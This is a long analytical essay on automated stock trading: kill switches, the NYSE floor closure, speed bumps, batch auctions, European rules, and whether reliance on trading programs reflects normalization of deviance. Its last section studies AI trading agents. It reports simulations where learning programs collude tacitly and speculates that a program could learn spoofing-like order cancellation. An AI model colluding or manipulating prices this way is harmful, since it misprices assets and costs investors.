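The power to stop a trading program depends on preparation. Knight Capital owned its faulty router and still took 45 minutes to stop it. US exchanges have since offered kill switches, which cancel a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. But stopping a program doesn't undo its trades. Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted shares when its router stopped, and it sold them to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

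Officials can close the whole market without waiting for a circuit breaker. The SEC can suspend trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US share trading stopped for four trading days.

One exchange cannot close the market by itself. On 8 July 2015 a software problem stopped trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m., but investors could still trade its stocks elsewhere, at a higher cost. The SEC (2016) found that the average spread on those stocks rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points in the minutes around the halt, and that the value of the shares available at the best prices fell by a fifth.

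### Why nobody could run it by hand

In 2009, investors and trading firms made about 22.1 million trades a day in NYSE-listed stocks. The exchange had about 2,000 floor brokers a few decades ago, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). If all 2,000 came back, worked in pairs, and each pair completed a trade every minute of the six-and-a-half-hour day, they would make 390,000 trades, less than 2% of the 2009 daily total.

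People would make larger trades than programs do, but if every trade were ten times as large, there would still be 2.2 million of them. Some of that volume is HFT firms trading shares with one another, which people wouldn't need to replace. If those trades make up half the total, the brokers would still face almost three times as many trades as they could handle.

Human traders would also have to follow prices on 17 exchanges. James Angel, a finance professor, told a U.S. Senate committee that the market is now "a complex network" rather than one exchange with a wooden floor. While Rule 611 remains in force, the other exchanges can also ignore any price that a person has to approve.

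Penny spreads would make it hard to pay human dealers. A dealer who costs $200,000 a year and earns a full cent on each share has to buy and resell 20 million shares to cover that cost, before any losses. When stocks were priced in eighths of a dollar, a dealer who earned an eighth on each share needed only 1.6 million. A market run by people would probably need much wider spreads, which investors would pay.

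Finally, most of the workforce has gone. The NYSE had only a few hundred floor brokers left by early 2020, and the CME closed most of its futures pits in 2015. Hiring replacements would not immediately restore what the old floor did well, because they would have to build up working relationships from nothing. When the NYSE moved a stock to another part of the floor, the specialist moved with it but most of the brokers did not. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings found that trading costs rose in the days around these moves. They read this as a sign that brokers and specialists who dealt with each other every day gave each other better terms.

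### The NYSE without its floor

In 2020 the NYSE tested the reverse case, a market with even fewer people. On 18 March its owner announced that the floor would close because of Covid-19, and from Monday 23 March all its trading was electronic. Designated market makers connected from elsewhere, while floor brokers could not trade at all. About 80% of the exchange's volume had already been electronic. The exchange did not lose a significant share of the market, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*

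It is harder to say whether the market worked as well without the floor, because the floor closed in the middle of a panic. Kolchin's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, a report for the securities industry's trade association, reports that average spreads rose 53% during the pandemic's volatility. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore attribute wider spreads to the closure when the pandemic caused them. The NYSE's own study, which found that spreads widened after the closure, has this weakness, and the exchange also had an interest in defending its floor.

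Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, studied the closure of the NYSE trading floor by comparing NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor. Spreads and pricing errors rose in the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. At that rate, a share typically mispriced by ten cents before the closure would be mispriced by 10.2 to 10.6 cents after it. The researchers also studied two partial reopenings, the first of which brought back about a quarter of the floor brokers. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

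*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that floor brokers did harm in the closing auction, which sets the official stock prices that index funds rely on. The NYSE let its floor brokers add orders late in the auction, but Nasdaq allowed no such orders. Price changes in the NYSE's auction were more likely than those in Nasdaq's to reverse afterwards, which suggests that the late orders had pushed prices off course. Evidence from the floor's closure supported this explanation.

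The two results are compatible, since brokers may have helped during the day and distorted the close. The problem at the close was probably their special access more than their judgement. Together the studies suggest that a few hundred people made a small difference to a market that machines already ran. They cannot show how the market would work without the machines, since nobody has tried removing them.

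### Slowing the machines down

Some reformers would keep the machines but reduce the advantage of speed. IEX, a trading venue that became an exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Suppose an investor has left an order there to buy at the midpoint between the best bid and offer in the country, and that midpoint is $20.01. The midpoint drops to $20.00, and a fast trader who sees this first sends an order to sell at $20.01. While IEX holds that order, its own computer receives the new prices and lowers the investor's bid to $20.00, so the fast trader can no longer sell to the investor at the old price.

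The NYSE opposed IEX's application and called it "unfair, complex and opaque", according to CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015). The SEC approved it anyway, after deciding that such a short delay was compatible with Regulation NMS. In July 2017 the NYSE copied the delay on NYSE American, a small exchange it owns.

IEX had brought stocks onto its new exchange in alphabetical order, so researchers could compare those that had moved with those still waiting. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) found that trading costs fell on average. Zhu's (2022) dissertation also found that IEX's delay improved the market, but that NYSE American's made little difference. The NYSE dropped that delay in 2019.

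Both exchanges were tiny. Markets Media, a trade publication, put IEX's share of displayed liquidity at about 0.6% in 2017 and that of NYSE American's predecessor at 0.2%. The design of the delay also matters. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha let traders pay to avoid its delay, which raised the profits of fast market makers there and worsened the market as a whole. Even a well-designed delay of this length gives no work back to people, because a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen, more than 500 times as long as IEX holds an order.

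Frequent batch auctions, which Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, would go further. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then fills as many as it can at a single price, so a trader gains nothing by arriving first within the interval. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, the world's fifteenth largest, ran auctions like this every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020.

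*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones, leaving out the worst months of the pandemic. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, suppliers of quotes lost 36.4% more to price movements, as the theory of the speed race predicts. They also kept 10.9% less, which offset part of this, but investors' trading costs still rose by 5.1%, or about 57 cents on a $10,000 purchase. In less active stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

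Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. The firm is a large high-frequency market maker, so it has a stake in continuous trading. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled and that volatility fell by 18% relative to Hong Kong. But volatility in Taiwan itself fell by only 5.5%. The rest of the 18% comes from a rise in Hong Kong, where volatility had started about a fifth as high. The firm also used volatility as a stand-in for the spread. Indriawan and colleagues also had to infer spreads during the auction period, but they used actual unfilled orders and chose comparison stocks more carefully, so their estimate of costs is more convincing.

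Slower trading is not always better, though. Taiwan shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that this improved trading overall. In Europe, Zhang and Ibikunle, in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, linked the growth of very short auctions to lower liquidity. Those auctions competed with continuous markets, so the result is weak evidence about a market that uses only auctions.

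The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018) explains the switch from auctions partly by noting that other major markets traded continuously. The switch also had a commercial advantage, since Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose, and exchanges earn fees on volume. An exchange that chooses to slow its market may therefore lose income, but a regulator could order every exchange to slow down at once. Taiwan's experience suggests that such a reform is practical. But computers also ran Taiwan's auctions, so the reform would slow machine trading without reversing it.

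### European rules and taxes

The first national law aimed specifically at high-frequency trading (HFT) took effect in Germany in May 2013. *Regulating automated trading* (2014), from the futures industry association FIA, highlights three requirements: HFT firms need a licence, face limits and fees if they send too many orders for each trade, and must label algorithm-generated orders. The definition of HFT includes sending more than 75,000 orders a day, according to the trade magazine Global Trading. That is about two and a half per second over a Frankfurt trading day.

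Supervisors can also demand the strategy and settings behind a labelled algorithm, as the derivatives exchange Eurex explains on its website. This is less than the source code that the CFTC tried and failed to get, but much more than US regulators routinely receive. The law also had a drawback. Haferkorn found in *High-Frequency Trading and Its Role in Fragmented Markets* that after the law took effect, the share prices of the same large companies in Frankfurt and on a rival venue drifted further apart, probably because firms did less arbitrage.

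The EU extended much of this approach to all its members in January 2018 through a law called MiFID II. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and have a kill switch that cancels all their waiting orders at once. Exchanges need a kill switch too, in case a firm cannot operate its own. Britain kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU. They gave the regulator grounds to fine Citigroup for its mistake in 2022, though they did not prevent it.

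Unlike the rules US regulators adopted after the Flash Crash, MiFID II also requires a firm whose program regularly makes markets to sign an agreement with the exchange to quote for at least half of the trading day. The duty lapses in "exceptional circumstances", such as volatility extreme enough to trigger pauses in most of the instruments in that part of the exchange. A European market maker therefore can't simply stop quoting one falling share, as an American one often can, but it can stop in a general crash.

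France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 introduced a tax on share purchases. It applied only to shares a buyer still held at the end of the day, so HFT firms owed little or none of it. Both countries added a separate charge on orders that a program changed or cancelled within half a second. France charged 0.01% on any such orders beyond 80% of a firm's total, and Italy charged 0.02% on any beyond 60%.

A firm that enters €10 million of orders and quickly cancels €9 million of them owes roughly €100 in France or €600 in Italy. The French charge covered only firms operating in France, at a time when many HFT firms traded from London, and it raised almost nothing. Both countries also exempted market making. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann studied the main French tax and found that it reduced trading, which in turn reduced liquidity. They found no sign that it improved the market by driving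 out harmful traders.

### When did it become too late?

After the crash of October 1987, exchanges could still restrict trading programs and rely on people, who already did most of the work. By the end of 2009, the NYSE had lost most of the trading in its own stocks, and its floor no longer handled most of the rest. Handing the market back to people probably became impractical between 2005 and 2009.

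The Flash Crash supports that date. When the NYSE briefly returned stocks to its floor traders that afternoon, sellers could go to other exchanges. But the market had not fully adapted to trading without people, either. As Hurricane Sandy approached New York in October 2012, the NYSE planned to close its floor and trade electronically, but brokerage firms doubted that the plan would work, and the market shut for two days. By 2020 the exchange had "regularly tested contingency plans" for trading without a floor, according to the news site Finextra, while no exchange has announced a plan for trading without computers.

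Someone could have foreseen this. In the 1970s, Fischer Black and the exchanges that resisted a national order book foresaw a market that would need its trading floors less. Angel says he warned the SEC in writing five times before the Flash Crash that the market was vulnerable to large glitches. But they were predicting lost jobs or breakdowns, and did not ask how long the market could still return to manual trading if it had to.

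A regulator could have measured how much of the market could be handed back to people. The NYSE knew how many brokers it had and how many orders they handled, so the regulator could have asked each year how much trading the floor could manage with the matching engines switched off. That amount would have shrunk over time. Reversal became more expensive each year, but there was no particular year in which it became impossible. In 2005 the SEC might reasonably have decided that keeping a human market in reserve was not worth the cost to investors.

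### Are rules enough?

The simplest reply to this is that people do not need to be able to run the market as long as they can control it. Telephone companies could not go back to manual switchboards, and hardly anyone wants them to. Investors need fair prices, working safeguards and somebody with the authority to stop trading.

This reply is fairly strong for shares, because a stock market can close safely. Investors still own their companies while it is shut, and the economy survived four days without share trading in 2001. If the machines fail, officials can close the market, so they do not need a human-run market as a backup. That works for days, but probably not for months, because pension funds and other investors need to sell shares to raise cash, and lenders need current prices for the shares they hold as security.

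A pause also has to end, and many of the buyers who return afterwards are the same firms' programs. Regulators know the market depends on these firms, so they can set conditions for them, but not conditions so strict that too many leave. France and Italy exempted market makers from their taxes, and the EU excused them from quoting in a general crash. These exemptions reflect that dependence, but they may well have been sensible, since Canada's charge on messages had left small investors worse off.

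To control trading through rules, regulators must also keep the legal power to make them. In November 2024, a federal court struck down the SEC's dealer rule, which would have required some proprietary trading firms to register. Those firms no longer had to register under the rule and went on trading as before.

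## Was this normalization of deviance or earned trust?

Over about forty years, regulators, exchanges and investors came to depend on trading programs that usually worked and occasionally failed badly. They may have had good evidence that the programs deserved their trust, or they may have grown used to warning signs because no disaster had followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, calls the second process the normalization of deviance, and British officials and researchers applied the idea to computer trading soon after the Flash Crash. The idea fits part of the record, because regulators came to tolerate a market in which buyers can disappear within minutes. But they also tightened some of their main limits on trading after the crash, whereas NASA accepted more and more damage to its space shuttles.

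### The shuttle's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket joint. A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan instead concluded from NASA's records that the managers and engineers had followed the rules but had agreed for years, mistakenly, that the seals were safe enough.

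The shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When a shuttle came back with eroded O-rings, engineers treated the erosion as a possible danger, analysed it and formally classed it as an "acceptable risk". The first such decision set a figure for how much erosion was safe, and the next successful flight turned that figure into a precedent. To use invented numbers, suppose engineers accept 1 millimetre of erosion, and a later flight returns with 1.2. They compare this with the 1 millimetre they had accepted rather than the original standard of zero, find the difference small, and accept 1.2 as well.

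| Element | At NASA | What would match it in the stock market |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | No erosion of the seals | A limit or duty set in advance |
| A signal | Erosion found after a flight | An event outside the limit, or a lapse in the duty |
| A reinterpretation | A formal finding that the erosion was acceptable | Officials or firms concluding that the event was harmless |
| Repetition | Each accepted level became the baseline for the next | More such events, with a looser standard each time |

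The pattern lasted because the signals were confusing. A flight with damage might be followed by several without any, so a repair seemed to have worked, and once damage became frequent it looked routine. Budgets and launch schedules discouraged delay. Senior reviewers knew about the erosion but relied on the project's engineers to interpret it. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the way NASA was organised hid how serious the problem was, although nobody meant to hide it.

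Nobody had to break a rule for any of this to happen. In 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each remaining flight leading up to Challenger. The commission's members were angry about the waivers, but each waiver was a signed record of an extra review.

### The argument that markets did the same

In *The Global Financial Markets*, a 2011 review for the UK government's Foresight project, Dave Cliff and Linda Northrop argue that the Flash Crash was at least partly a result of normalization of deviance. Cliff is a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, and Northrop worked on very large software systems at Carnegie Mellon University. They point out that people in the markets had seen share prices move very fast and knew this could lead to a crash. The London Stock Exchange had adopted automatic trading pauses for individual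 shares soon after the 1987 crash. In 2008 the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, proposed circuit breakers in a report on the subprime crisis, but the idea seems to have met resistance in the United States until May 2010.

This shows that a known safeguard was missing, but not why. Cliff and Northrop do not identify who resisted the pauses or what reasons they gave. An exchange might oppose a pause because it thinks fast crashes are harmless, which would be normalization, or because it expects to lose business to a rival that keeps trading. American markets also had some protection already, since market-wide halts had existed since 1988.

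They suggest that the process continued after the crash, because people accepted the new circuit breakers as a complete solution. Their evidence for this is weaker, and they call some of it anecdotal. On 1 September 2010 the volume of quotes exceeded the peak of 6 May and no official body investigated, but a surge in quotes is not the same as a crash. Their comparison with NASA is more persuasive. After Challenger, NASA fixed the O-rings and believed the shuttle was safe. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia to a different fault, a strike by insulating foam, which had also happened on 64 earlier missions.

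Cliff and Northrop also think that the world's financial system "dodged a bullet" on 6 May. They argue that if prices had collapsed just before the New York close, traders in Tokyo would have seen a record one-day fall with no explanation and sold, and Europe would have followed. This is possible, but the E-mini trades through most of the night, and that day it began to recover within seconds of its pause in Chicago, so American prices might well have bounced back before Tokyo opened.

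The project's final report, the Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), repeats the argument in much the same words. It lists normalization as a social cause of instability, alongside technical causes such as feedback loops between programs. More than 150 academics and experts contributed to the project, which gives the report some weight. But Cliff was one of the experts who oversaw it, so the report does not independently confirm his view.

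### Haldane on the race for speed

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, brought the idea to a wider audience in *The race to zero* (2011), which describes trading firms as being in an arms race that nobody may win. The average order on the NYSE had taken about 20 seconds to fill a decade earlier and now took about one. The fastest trades anywhere took around 10 millionths of a second. Each firm had to keep up to stay in business, but the race could leave a market with plenty of buyers on calm days and very few in a crisis.

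Haldane agreed that trading had become cheaper. Relative to volatility, the spread on the largest British shares had fallen by about nine-tenths since 2004. But he warned that measuring the spread relative to volatility might itself normalize deviance. Suppose the spread is 0.1% on a day when volatility is 1%, and 1% on a day when volatility is 10%. The ratio is 0.1 on both days, so a chart of it would look normal, even though trading costs ten times as much on the second day.

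Haldane also compared large American shares in 1990–2004 and 2005–10. In the later period, volatility was about 10 percentage points higher and the correlation between shares was about 8 points higher, so shares were more likely to fall together. But the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which would have raised both figures under any trading system. He acknowledged that factors other than high-frequency trading might explain the increases.

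Haldane called the Flash Crash a "near miss" and argued that regulators should act without waiting for a second one to show that it wasn't a fluke. "To wait is to normalise deviance," he said. That is good advice if acting has few downsides, but treating every delay as normalization makes the concept too broad. A regulator might wait because the evidence is unclear or because the proposed remedy could do harm. Haldane himself said that one remedy, a minimum lifetime for orders, would probably make trading more expensive on ordinary days.

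### Accidents that need no lapse in judgement

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, offered an explanation for accidents that does not depend on anyone lowering a standard. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he studied failures such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Cliff and Northrop summarise him, serious accidents are essentially inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

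The Flash Crash fits this description well. The arbitrage programs, the trading firms' automatic stops and the stub quotes each worked roughly as designed. Haldane thought markets were becoming more complex as trading spread across more venues, and more tightly coupled as it got faster.

Under Perrow's theory, the Flash Crash is weak evidence for normalization of deviance, because a crash could have happened even if nobody had become complacent. Vaughan's theory requires that people repeatedly decided to accept warning signs before the crash, while Perrow's requires only a system prone to such accidents.

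His theory has a weakness too, because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. It would fit both a market that crashed every month and one that crashed once a century. Research on aircraft-carrier crews and hospital emergency rooms has found that some organisations run dangerous operations with few accidents. In markets, a pause loosens the coupling by giving people time to act, as the five-second halt in Chicago probably did. But safeguards can also add complexity, as the halts in exchange-traded funds did in August 2015.

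### The case for earned trust

Trust in trading programs is earned if it is based on evidence that could have counted against them. On the earned-trust view, regulators changed the rules in public, fixed what broke and saw trading get cheaper, and no disaster followed.

Openness is the best part of this defence, though Vaughan's research weakens it. NASA's review before each launch was formal, adversarial and open to everyone involved, and it still approved flights with damaged seals. The SEC's debate over Regulation NMS was more open. NASA's reviewers mostly relied on the analysis of the engineers whose work they were reviewing, whereas the SEC received objections from rival businesses with money at stake, and two commissioners published a dissent. But the SEC's debate was about competition and fair prices. An open debate doesn't protect against a risk that nobody raises, and the SEC did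 not ask who would buy in a panic until January 2010.

New rules after failures are weaker evidence, because NASA also made repairs. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says its engineers would find out what had gone wrong "and fix it so it didn't happen again". After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, tracked faults more carefully and created a new safety office. But Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended. The safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. The reforms dealt with procedures more than with the pressure to keep launching.

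Reform after the Flash Crash was similarly lopsided. Regulators and exchanges adopted trading pauses and price bands but dropped the proposals that would have changed firms' incentives to leave a falling market. One difference in the markets' favour is that the market-wide halts passed a real test in March 2020, although prices fell more slowly that month than they do in a flash crash.

Better trading on ordinary days is good evidence only about ordinary days. The Government Office for Science found that computer trading had cut the cost of trading and made prices more efficient. It found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had raised volatility. It also warned against judging a market's safety by its average volatility, because feedback loops may be harmless most of the time but cause very large swings in exceptional conditions.

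The absence of a catastrophic market crash since 2010 proves even less. The shuttle had completed 24 flights without a fatal failure before the Challenger disaster. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 20 on every flight, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The smaller market failures are more informative because they show how much damage the safeguards let through, and in US shares that damage has been modest.

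### Four elements, one at a time

The stock market's standard for a crisis was the NYSE specialists' duty to buy when the public was short of buyers. That duty covered less and less of the market as trading moved to venues and firms that had never had it. NASA engineers kept reviewing and changing their standard, but no regulator ever decided to weaken the specialists' duty year by year. It lost most of its force without any review at which somebody could have objected.

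Of the elements of normalization of deviance, the warning signal is the clearest here. The 1987 crash had shown what automatic selling could do, and James Angel had warned the SEC repeatedly before 2010. A briefing paper by Cliff, which discussed the danger of normalization in high-frequency trading, reached the British government nine days before the Flash Crash. According to the Tax Justice Network (2012), a campaign group, Haldane said in April 2012 that there had been hundreds of "mini-crashes" since the Flash Crash.

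Officials banned the quotes that had made trades at a penny possible, but they accepted that buyers might leave the market. The SEC's chairman said it may have been appropriate for firms to withdraw on 6 May, and European law later excused market makers from quoting in exceptional conditions.

But NASA's engineers came to believe that flying with eroded seals was safe, while most of the officials who wrote about flash crashes still described them as dangerous and expected more. The central bankers who studied sterling's fall in 2016 even thought that such events were spreading, though they wrote about it calmly. The officials seem to have judged that cheap trading was worth an occasional crash. That judgement may be mistaken, but it didn't depend on believing that the danger had gone away.

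Normalization of deviance may describe some trading firms better than it describes regulators. In Citigroup's 2022 error, the trader faced a list of 711 warnings and overrode every one that could be overridden. Warnings this numerous easily become routine, as O-ring damage did at NASA. We can't tell from a single incident whether this had happened at Citigroup, but supervisors had been criticising its trading controls since 2018.

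**Repetition.** Sudden crashes have recurred, but for Vaughan's pattern to hold, the standard would also have had to loosen each time. Of the six main limits below, three became stricter and three became looser.

| Limit | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE curb on index arbitrage | Applied on volatile days | Dropped in 2007 | Looser |
| Fall that halts the whole market | 10% | 7%, from 2013 | Stricter |
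| Length of a market-wide halt | Up to two hours | Usually 15 minutes, from 2013 | Looser |
| Move allowed in a large company's shares | 10% before a pause | Usually 5%, from 2013 | Stricter |
| Price error that cancels trades in a broad crash | 60% on 6 May 2010 | 30%, from September 2010 | Stricter |
| Reopening price after a pause | Narrow limits at some exchanges | Limits widen in steps, from 2017 | Looser |

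Two of the three looser limits have reasonable explanations. Exchanges widened the reopening limits because of what happened to fund prices in August 2015. They relied on an advisory committee's opinion, not a test, when they shortened the market-wide halts, but they also made the halts easier to trigger.

The NYSE's curb on index arbitrage comes closest to Vaughan's pattern. The exchange introduced it after the 1987 crash and dropped it two and a half years before the Flash Crash, arguing that it no longer served its purpose. A long period without a crash can make any safeguard look unnecessary. But Vaughan's pattern is a series of ever-looser standards, and this was one exchange dropping one rule. The rule had also become less useful, because the exchange was losing market share to rivals that the curb did not cover.

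### What would settle it?

Regulators could create better evidence by setting a threshold for investigation before the next crash. They might announce that they will investigate and publish a report whenever the S&P 500 falls 3% within ten minutes and recovers most of the loss within an hour. Later raising the figure to 5% would be learning if investigations of 3% falls had found little harm, but normalization if the reason was that such falls had become common and nothing terrible had happened. No such threshold exists at present, so regulators can pay less attention to flash crashes without anyone being able to show it.

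Records from the years before 2010 could help too. Vaughan overturned the official account of Challenger only because she could see what people at NASA had thought at the time. The archive held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nobody has published a comparable study of the SEC, the exchanges and the trading firms. If their internal papers from 2005 to 2010 cite the lack of crashes as a reason to worry less, Cliff and Northrop's reading would be much stronger. If the papers show that people expected an occasional crash and thought cheaper trading was worth it, then they accepted the risk knowingly. The papers might also show that hardly anyone had considered the question, in which case neither "normalization" nor "earned trust" would be accurate.

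## Are AI trading agents repeating the pattern?

In late 2026 few financial firms let AI agents act with much independence, and officials had been warning about AI trading since at least 2024. By the time the SEC asked how high-frequency trading firms behaved under stress, those firms probably accounted for more than half of US share trading. The warnings about AI came at an earlier stage, but so far they have led to surveys, simulations and guidance, and very little that limits what a trading agent may do.

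### What is new about an agent?

An AI trading agent chooses and carries out trades with little or no human approval of each step. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, uses "agentic AI" more broadly for systems that can act autonomously to reach goals somebody has set.

People wrote the rules for earlier trading programs or, if the programs learned from data, chose what to predict and how to use the predictions. An agent gets a goal, such as earning the best return on $10 million without losing more than 5%, and has to work out the rest. It might read the transcript of a company's call with investors, notice that the company is short of a component, and, without being told to, look up who else buys that component. It might then write a program to test the idea on past prices and sell 10,000 shares in another company through an ordinary execution algorithm.

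Some AI trading agents learn a strategy by trial and error, repeating whatever made money. Others use a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text and can reason about situations it has never traded in. Language models take far longer to answer than the few millionths of a second that decide a race on the London Stock Exchange, so they are unlikely to replace the programs that quote prices. They are better suited to choosing what to trade, the one task of the five in the 1970 comparison that people mostly kept.

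False reports can also mislead an agent that reads text. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Programs that scanned headlines probably contributed to the fall. An agent could check such a report against other sources, which those programs mostly couldn't, but it would also read far more text that somebody might have planted.

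### How many firms use them?

The best recent figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's round-up, reports that 105 firms completed it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) is the source for the two middle rows.

| Agents in use | Share of firms | Number of firms |
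|---|---:|---:|
| Any, mostly supporting decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Able to act within set restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Able to act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Able to act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

A headline could therefore say either that four-fifths of financial firms use AI agents or that almost none let them run freely. The survey also covers every use of AI in finance, so the two firms in the last row may not be using their agents to trade. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, according to *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. As with the old estimates of high-frequency trading, the figure depends on what the survey counts.

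There is less evidence on trading itself. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She based this on a review by an industry standards body. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders aren't neutral judges of how soon software will replace them, but their view is consistent with the surveys.

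Research and trading can be hard to separate. If an agent recommends trades and a fund manager accepts 99 out of 100, the agent is making most of the decisions. Approval also gets harder as volume grows. A person who spends one minute on each of 500 proposed orders needs more than eight hours a day. Breeden said that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". The Citigroup trader who clicked through a list of 711 warnings in 2022 is a reason to think she is right.

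### Programs that learned to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), finance professors Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a market where a few trading programs learn by trial and error. The programs are the informed traders, which get news about an asset's value in each round. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price. If the informed traders all buy heavily on good news, they push the price close to the true value and leave themselves little profit, so a cartel would buy less.

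Each informed trader was a program using Q-learning. It keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each size of trade in each situation, and updates the relevant entry after every trade:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)*

α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ sets how much weight it gives later profits. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still learned to restrain their trading, and earned more than competing traders would have. The researchers measured profits on a scale where competition scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1. For example, if traders would earn $100 each by competing and $120 each as a cartel, programs that earn $114 each score 0.7.

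The researchers found two ways this could happen. One arose in markets with little random trading and prices that responded weakly to information. If one program traded too heavily, an unusually large price move revealed it, and the others responded by trading heavily too, which destroyed the profit. The programs learned to hold back because doing so earned more. Human cartels can enforce a deal in the same way.

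The other way requires no threats and little intelligence. Suppose a bold trade earns $50 on average and a cautious one earns $40, and a program has both estimates right. Then one bold trade loses $100. If α is 0.1 and the program ignores later profits, its estimate for bold trades drops to $35. It switches to cautious trades and rarely tries a bold one again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of $200 would have raised the estimate to $65, but the program would have kept making bold trades, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, and it affects bold trades more because their results vary more. Programs that all learn this way therefore end up cautious and profit from one another's caution. The researchers call this mechanism "artificial stupidity".

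In both cases prices reveal less about what the asset is worth, and the market can become less liquid. The law is poorly prepared for this, because American price-fixing law requires an agreement, and spoofing, to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, requires an intention to cancel the order. A program might learn that large, quickly cancelled orders move prices in its favour, and do what Sarao did without anyone having intended to cancel the orders.

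It is unclear how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs were simple, and they had a very long time to adapt to one another in a market whose rules never changed. Real firms retrain their models, go bankrupt and face new rivals. A newcomer who traded more aggressively could take the profit that the other traders were forgoing, unless those traders learned to punish it. The best evidence that learned collusion can occur outside a simulation comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and her colleagues had to infer which stations used pricing software, but they found that margins rose after competing stations appeared to adopt it.

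### Do language models follow the crowd?

A language model may behave quite differently from a Q-learning program because it has been trained on text about markets before it makes its first trade. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper. They gave language models a herding experiment that other economists had run on finance professionals.

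In a simple version of the game, an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal odds. Traders act one after another, and each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at $50. If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the hint was favorable, and the price goes to $70. A second purchase takes it to about $84. If the third trader then gets an unfavorable hint, it cancels out one of the favorable ones, so the asset is worth $70 to this trader, who should sell at $84. A trader who buys anyway because the first two did is herding, and loses money on average.

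Hansen and Lee found that the models relied on their own hints more than people had, and herded less. This is the best experimental support for the idea that AI could make markets calmer. But in settings where following others was profitable, the researchers could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. The models had also picked up some human biases.

In a panic, following others is often profitable. In an invented example, a $100 million fund has 100 equal investors and holds $10 million in cash and the rest in shares. Half the investors withdraw at once, at full value. The fund pays out its cash and raises the other $40 million by selling $44.4 million of shares at a 10% discount. The remaining 50 investors are left with about $45.6 million, so each has lost about 9% by staying. An agent that looks after its client's money will try to leave first, and it can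 do so faster than a person. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, made a similar point in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, the FPC thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent does what its owner intended.

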